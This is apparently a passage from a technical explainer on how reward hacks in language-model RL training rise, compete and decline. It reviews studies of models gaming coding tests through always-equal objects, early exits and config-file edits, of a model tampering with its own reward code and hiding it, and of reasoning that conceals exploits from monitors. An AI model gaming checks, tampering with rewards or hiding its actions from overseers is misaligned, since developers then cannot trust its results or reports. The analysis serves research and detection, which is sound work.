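ln O(t) = ln O(0) + 0.7t + (k/0.3 − 1) ln(0.99 + 0.01 e^(0.3t)).

The table shows when the severe hack reaches half of all outputs, given the usual starting shares of 99%, 1% and one in a million. When developers block the mild hack, its share drops to zero and the other two behaviors keep their ratio.

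| Effect of practicing the mild hack | Mild hack left alone | Blocked at t = 10 | Blocked from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 23.2 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Equal to the competition (k = 0.3) | 19.7 | 19.5 | 19.7 |
| Twice the competition (k = 0.6) | 18.1 | 19.2 | 19.7 |

Under pure competition, blocking the mild hack at t = 10 makes the severe hack arrive about 3.5 time units earlier. With k = 0.6, the same intervention delays it by about 1.2 time units. The delay is small because the severe hack can still spread through its own reward.

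The effect of a block also depends on its timing. With k = 0.6, blocking the mild hack delays the severe hack only before about t = 14.6, when the mild hack has 43% of outputs. Blocking it slightly later hastens the severe hack. By then the mild hack has already contributed most of what it will to the severe hack's growth, so the block mainly removes a competitor. Waiting to patch a mild hack until it is common could therefore make the severe hack arrive sooner, even if the mild hack had been a stepping stone to it.

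The two models also differ without any intervention. Under pure competition, the log-odds of the severe hack against honest work rise in a straight line with a slope of 0.7. With k = 0.6, the slope increases toward 1.3 as the mild hack spreads. However, an upward bend alone is weak evidence for the second model, because plain softmax policy gradient also makes a rare behavior grow faster as it becomes more common.

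Honest work could also be a stepping stone if, as Wu and Tang suggest, their models learned during the honest phase what passes.

### Reward tampering after milder forms of cheating

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), the best-known experiment on such escalation, trained a model on a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the first, the model could earn reward by repeating a user's political views. Later ones rewarded actions such as altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. The final environment gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the part that calculated its reward. This environment was only for testing, so training never directly rewarded the model for changing the code.

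The model changed its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of them it also hid the change. A comparison model, which Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. The upper limit on its true rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 in 100,000, which is about 46 times lower than the first model's rate after the curriculum.

This is evidence for transfer, because competition alone cannot make a model more likely to do something that training never rewards. The experiment therefore supports a positive k, but it doesn't show whether k exceeds the threshold above which transfer outweighs competition, because tampering and the milder forms of cheating never competed for reward in the same environment.

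When Anthropic also retrained models to stop being sycophantic, tampering became much rarer but did not disappear. If the two behaviors were linked only by competition, removing sycophancy would not have made tampering rarer relative to honest work. The drop suggests that they share an underlying tendency. But the retraining came after the model had learned both behaviors, and it trained the model to behave differently rather than just withholding reward for sycophancy, so it does not show what would have happened if the model had never learned to be sycophantic. Adding training for harmlessness did not significantly change the tampering rate.

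Reviews differ on how strong the study's evidence is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a clear pattern of escalation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only a weak positive signal, because the rates were below 1% and such a curriculum may not arise naturally. The researchers had also told the model that it was in training and given it a hidden scratchpad for its reasoning.

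Later experiments found transfer in other settings. The survey cites work in which models trained on examples of low-stakes hacks later found new hacks in new environments. It also cites a study of realistic coding environments that linked learned reward hacking to later sabotage. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to game coding tests also became more sycophantic, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy.

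### Understanding the grader before exploiting it

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* looks for an intermediate step in what a model knows rather than in what it does. The researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 3,200 programming problems with incomplete tests. Its programs could exploit these tests by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting early, or adding a configuration file that changes how the tests run.

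At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of problems with proposed solutions. They asked whether each solution solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and, if it could pass without solving the problem, how. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The paper calls the combined ability PRIME, after its title.

| Ability or behavior | Step at which it passed the paper's threshold |
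|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests would accept it | 47 |
| Explaining how it could exploit the tests | 103 |
| Sustained hacking (at least 25% of outputs) | 164 |

The model could therefore explain exploits about 60 steps before it used them regularly. About a third of the exploit explanations it gave when asked directly did not appear in its reasoning during training.

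The answers also helped predict hacking. The researchers measured the fraction of known hacks for which the model answered all three questions well. Checkpoints that scored high on this measure but hacked in fewer than 5% of outputs reached a hacking rate of 37% after 20 more steps. Checkpoints that already hacked in 15–30% of outputs but scored low reached only 25%.

To test whether the ability matters for hacking, the researchers removed the corresponding directions from the model's internal activations. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding without an evaluator barely changed, from 61% to 59%. The model also wrote fewer programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones, so the intervention affected more than outright hacks. These results are evidence that a trained model uses the ability when it hacks, but they don't show whether acquiring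 it earlier made hacking start sooner.

In another experiment, the researchers switched to a reward based on the complete tests at about step 180, when the model hacked in 40% of its outputs. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's answers about exploits hardly changed. When the researchers restored the original reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps to reach that level at the start of training.

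The paper presents the hacks' fast return as consistent with the ability having persisted, but a higher starting share alone could also explain it. Suppose a hack with a fixed reward advantage takes 22 steps to grow from 3% to 25%. Under plain softmax policy gradient, the same hack would take 164 steps to reach 25% if it started at about 0.4%. Under the replicator equation, the same 164-step rise would require a starting share of about seven in a billion, which is too rare for training to sample reliably. Knowing the hacks' share before training would therefore help show how much of the faster return requires an improved ability.

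Neither the PRIME study nor Anthropic's curriculum separates the help one hack gives another as a stepping stone from the competition between them. The PRIME study blocked some exploits and left others open, but only from step 180, after hacking had taken hold. In the stepping-stone model, a block that late can hasten another hack even when the blocked one had been helping it. A cleaner test would start several runs from the same model with both a mild and a severe hack available, and several more with the mild one blocked from the first step. If the severe hack took over later in the blocked runs than in the others, the mild hack's help must have outweighed its competition.

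## What a fall in one hack does and does not show

Suppose a developer sees copied answers drop from two thirds of outputs to one third. If rewards are fixed and training follows the replicator equation exactly, the average reward must now be higher than the reward for copying. That is possible only if better rewarded behaviors are already common enough to outweigh the worse rewarded ones. For a hack with reward r_i, the condition is

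Σ_better w_j (r_j − r_i) > Σ_worse w_k (r_i − r_k).

The left side adds up how much more each higher-earning behavior earns than the hack, weighted by that behavior's share. The right side adds up how much less each lower-earning behavior earns, weighted the same way. This is why the severe hack in the worked example already had 15% of outputs when the mild hack peaked.

If the reward has a known maximum R, the developer can also calculate how common the better rewarded behaviors must be. Each of their outputs earns at most R − r_i more than the hack, so their combined share G satisfies

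G ≥ (r̄ − r_i) / (R − r_i).

If copying earns a reward of 0.6, the maximum is 1, and the average is 0.8, then at least half of all outputs come from behaviors that earn more than copying. The developer can work this out from the reward log without knowing what those behaviors are. But they could be honest solutions or a worse hack, and the example with swapped labels showed that the curve for copying would look the same either way.

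We can conclude less from a hack's fall under plain softmax policy gradient, because a rare hack can lose share while still earning above-average reward, and it may later come back.

### Hacking that disappeared along with the reward

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe a different kind of decline. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and wanted to use open models to reproduce Anthropic's finding that models that learned to hack their coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

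The experiments used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. To train them, the experiments used programming problems from CodeContests and the algorithm DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Three exploits worked in this environment: an object that counts as equal to anything, an early exit, and an added configuration file. These are the same types as in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*.

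In the main setting, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. A correctly formatted response earned 1, and passing the tests earned 4 more, so every working exploit earned 5, the same as a correct program. The researchers trained each model with KL penalties of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. In a second setting, they left the exploits out of the prompt and fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the exploits. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

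In the main setting, all four models learned to hack at most of the penalty strengths, but one Olmo-32B run learned to hack and then lost the behavior. Golechha and colleagues report in an appendix that in "a number of runs" with long training, the reward collapsed to near zero, and the model later relearned hacking more robustly. Their example is an Olmo-32B run on APPS, an easier collection of programming problems. They have no explanation for this and say it may just be a flaw in the training process. They report a combined hacking rate, not a separate one for each exploit.

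Competition among the three exploits cannot explain the collapse. All three earned the same reward when they worked, so replacing one with another would have left total hacking and the average reward unchanged. A more reliable exploit could have displaced one that failed more often, but the average reward would then have risen.

The fall in reward also rules out displacement by a behavior outside these three, because under exact gradients, competition at fixed rewards never lowers the average reward. The model did not switch to solving the problems either, because correct programs would have kept the reward high. If the plotted reward includes the point for formatting, the model had also stopped producing well-formed responses, which would suggest a general breakdown.

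The reward may have collapsed because the trainer skips any group whose outputs all earn the same reward, since such a group gives no signal. Once nearly every output is a successful hack, the trainer skips most groups, so each update depends on the few that remain and is noisier. A reader of the post suggested a link to grokking, where a network suddenly generalizes long after memorizing its training data. Grokking might explain why the second rise was more robust, but not why the reward collapsed. Sorting outputs from the low point into malformed responses, failed exploits and honest failures would help narrow down the cause.

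### Other reasons for a decline

A hack can become rarer, or seem to, for several reasons other than a better rewarded competitor.

| Cause | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The fall is small for the sample size, or does not recur with other random seeds |
| Patched loophole or changed reward | The hack's own average reward drops first, at a known step |
| Changed task mix | The overall rate falls, but the rate on a fixed set of problems does not |
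| Stronger KL penalty | All shares move back toward their starting values, and average reward falls |
| Hack in a form the detector misses | Detected hacking falls and reward stays high, but verified correct answers do not make up the difference |
| Unstable training | Reward falls, and failures or malformed outputs replace the hack |

If a hack's true share is 30%, its measured share in a batch of 256 outputs has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a drop from 32% to 27% between two steps could easily be noise.

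A change in the task mix can have a much larger effect. Suppose a model copies answers on 60% of hard problems and 10% of easy ones. If the proportion of hard problems drops from 80% to 20%, copying falls from 50% of outputs to 20%, even though the model has not changed.

The effect of a patch is easy to identify because the developer knows when the patch was made. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, hacking fell after the switch to complete tests, and the share of programs that passed both sets of tests recovered toward 49%. In AISI's collapse, by contrast, the reward fell to near zero even though the exploits still worked.

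Blocking one hack may not delay hacking for long. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs but rejected from the start the pattern that had taken hold first. A different pattern took hold, only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* also reports a decline in hacking with no competitor. The researchers trained one copy of the model on random rewards between 0 and 1, and hacking dropped from about 40% of outputs to 4–7%. Every behavior earned the same average reward, so under the replicator equation the shares would have stayed constant. Noisy updates could have changed them, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

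A stronger KL penalty can reverse the succession. Suppose training in the main worked example has stopped under a penalty of 0.05, and the developers then double the penalty. Under natural gradient ascent, the shares retrace their path, and the mild hack falls from 65% to 17% as honest work recovers. Average reward drops from 0.63 to 0.35. If a better-rewarded behavior had displaced the mild hack, average reward would have risen.

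A KL penalty can also hide a hack from a detector that reads the model's reasoning. In *Preliminary investigation* (2026), UK AISI trained Olmo-32B with three random seeds, with and without a penalty of 0.02. The models learned to hack either way. With the penalty, their reasoning much more often described an ordinary attempt to solve the problem, even when the submitted code contained an exploit. The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the training loss. In Qwen-2.5-32B, reasoning and output disagreed in about 70% of cases without the penalty and in nearly all cases with it.

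Models hardly need reasoning to use these exploits. A reader tested one of the checkpoints from the original AISI post with its reasoning deleted, and it still hacked in all 20 samples. A detector that searches the reasoning for words such as "exploit" could therefore show a decline in hacking when hacking is actually increasing.

### A procedure for investigating a decline

A developer can separate most of these causes with a few measurements at each checkpoint.

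1. Sample the model on the same set of problems each time. Record the training reward, and run a stricter check that the model cannot influence.
2. Sort the outputs by strategy, including failed attempts, and count each hack separately. Identify hacks from the code and its effects, not only from the reasoning.
3. Track total hacking and verified correct answers, both as shares of all outputs.
4. Collect outputs that earn high reward but fail the stricter check and match no known hack. Read a sample of them.
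5. Compare the average reward with the average reward of the declining hack.
6. Plot the log-odds between pairs of behaviors, and compare the slopes with the differences in reward.

The stricter check matters because training reward can be high even when most answers are wrong. In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence, but the checker tested only the last two. After GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, although only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of test answers were correct.

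The third step specifies all outputs because, as Moya and colleagues point out, hacks can fall as a share of accepted outputs while becoming more common overall. If the checker accepts 20% of outputs and 50% of those are hacks, hacks make up 10% of all outputs. If it later accepts 80% of outputs and 37.5% of those are hacks, hacks make up 30% of all outputs.

Unexplained passes need reading because some are honest mistakes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker covers them all. The researchers measured hacking by the difference between the flawed and secure checkers' rewards. In one training run, many of the apparent hacks were ordinary programs with bugs that the flawed checker's tests missed. This measure would therefore fall if a model wrote fewer bugs,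 even if deliberate hacking stayed the same.

The following invented log covers 1,000 outputs per checkpoint on the route-planning task. An output gets a reward of 1 if it passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise. Copying passes 60% of the time. Rewriting the tests passes 50% of the time, because the script is read-only in half of the tasks.

| Step | Copying answers | Rewriting the tests | Verified correct | Failed, no hack found | Passed, unexplained | Average reward |
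|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 50 | 120 | 280 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 577 | 43 | 56 | 132 | 192 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 437 | 24 | 17 | 41 | 481 | 0.77 |
| 250 | 210 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 770 | 0.90 |

Between steps 150 and 250, the two known hacks fall from 62% of outputs to 22%, while average reward rises from 0.62 to 0.90. By step 250, verified correct answers have almost disappeared, and 77% of outputs pass for no known reason. A developer who counted every output outside the two hacks as honest work would wrongly conclude that honest work had risen from 38% to 78%.

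The developer reads some of these outputs and finds that they exit early and signal success. This hack passes every time, so it earns a reward of 1.0. By step 150, the average reward is higher than the 0.6 that copying earns, and copying then declines, as the replicator equation predicts.

The log-odds also fit the replicator equation. The log-odds of exiting early against copying rise by 1.2 every 50 steps, while those of copying against rewriting the tests rise by about 0.3. The first pair differ in reward by 0.4 and the second by 0.1, so the slopes and the reward differences both have a ratio of about 4 to 1. This test is demanding when there are many behaviors, because one learning speed has to fit every pair. However, it is specific to the replicator equation, and plain policy gradient can fail it even when reward causes the displacement.

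The copying column would be the same if the outputs in the "unexplained" column had been correct programs, but the conclusion would be the opposite. Only the stricter check distinguishes the two cases.

### Estimating exploits while they are rare

By the time a hack is being displaced, its successor is common enough to find by reading outputs. A developer would prefer to find it earlier, when it might appear once in a million outputs. In 2026, EleutherAI tested a method for this based on importance sampling. The method samples from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then gives each result a smaller weight to correct for the oversampling.

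The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning. They then let this copy, the donor, write out its reasoning on a problem and gave the first few words to the original model to continue. If the continuation contained a working exploit, they counted it with the weight

p(y) / q(y),

where p(y) is the probability that the original model would have written the opening words y itself, and q(y) is the donor's probability. If the donor writes an opening once in a hundred times and the original model once in a million, each exploit that follows it counts as 1/10,000. The average over all attempts, with failures counted as zero, estimates how often the original model exploits without help.

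They tested this on GPT-OSS-20B while fine-tuning it on other exploits, because fine-tuning was cheaper and more predictable than reinforcement learning. They sampled up to 64 ordinary completions per problem to measure the true rate.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
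| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At checkpoints 1 and 15, the estimates were about 100,000 times too low. Later estimates were much closer, although some exceeded 100%, which is possible because the weights can be greater than 1. The early estimates depended on one to ten successful exploits with very unequal weights. The method was also a poor match for most early exploits, because its openings already discussed exploits and most early exploits came with no such reasoning.

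An error this large would make a forecast of displacement badly wrong. In the main worked example, the severe hack overtakes the mild one at t = 23. A developer who underestimated the severe hack's starting share by a factor of 100,000 would predict from the replicator equation that this happens at about t = 52. A low estimate of that share is therefore not good evidence that a run will end before a worse hack takes over.

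The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Over the first few checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated the exploit types that later exceeded 10% of outputs from those that did not. But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten that stayed at or below 10% came from control models that had not trained on exploits. EleutherAI cautions that separating these cases was much easier than predicting which exploits will emerge within one reinforcement learning run. Monitoring known exploits can also miss a new one.

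### Can an unseen successor explain any decline?

A skeptic could object that the displacement explanation is impossible to refute. Researchers choose the behavior classes, often after seeing the outputs, so whenever a hack declines, they can attribute the decline to a better-rewarded behavior that nobody has identified yet.

The inequality implies that the proposed successor cannot be both rare and responsible for the decline. At step 200 in the invented log, the average reward is 0.77, copying earns 0.6 and the maximum is 1, so at least 43% of outputs must come from behaviors that earn more than copying. If a developer read 20 random outputs, the chance that none came from those behaviors would be less than 1 in 50,000. The developer might not recognize the strategy, but would see outputs that passed without copying.

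The objection is stronger when researchers define behaviors by their results. With pass-or-fail rewards, the class of all passing outputs always earns the maximum, so any improvement would count as displacement by definition. Researchers can avoid this by grouping outputs by strategy, including failed attempts, and fixing the groups before looking at how their shares change. They could define the groups on one training run and test the prediction on another.

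The experiment by Lyu and colleagues comes close to this standard. They took their 14 patterns from earlier papers and identified them with fixed rules, which correctly classified all 6,123 labeled examples and flagged none of 12,500 genuine solutions. In six runs, a second pattern took hold after the first, and in all six the judge accepted the second more often than the first. If the judge had accepted the second less often, that would have been evidence against the displacement explanation.

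Three observations would count against displacement in a particular run. If the average reward fell substantially while rewards and tasks stayed fixed, neither the replicator equation nor plain policy gradient could explain the hack's decline through competition. If the average rose but stayed below the hack's reward on the same problems, the replicator explanation would fail, though plain policy gradient might still work. If a large random sample contained no growing strategy that earned more than the hack, the supposed successor would not exist.

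The most direct test is to continue training a copy of the model with the suspected successor hack blocked. In the main worked example, the developers could make the test script read-only at t = 25, so that rewriting it earned nothing. Copying should then immediately start to recover from 31% of outputs and eventually exceed 90%. If it kept falling at the same rate, competition from the severe hack could not be causing the fall.
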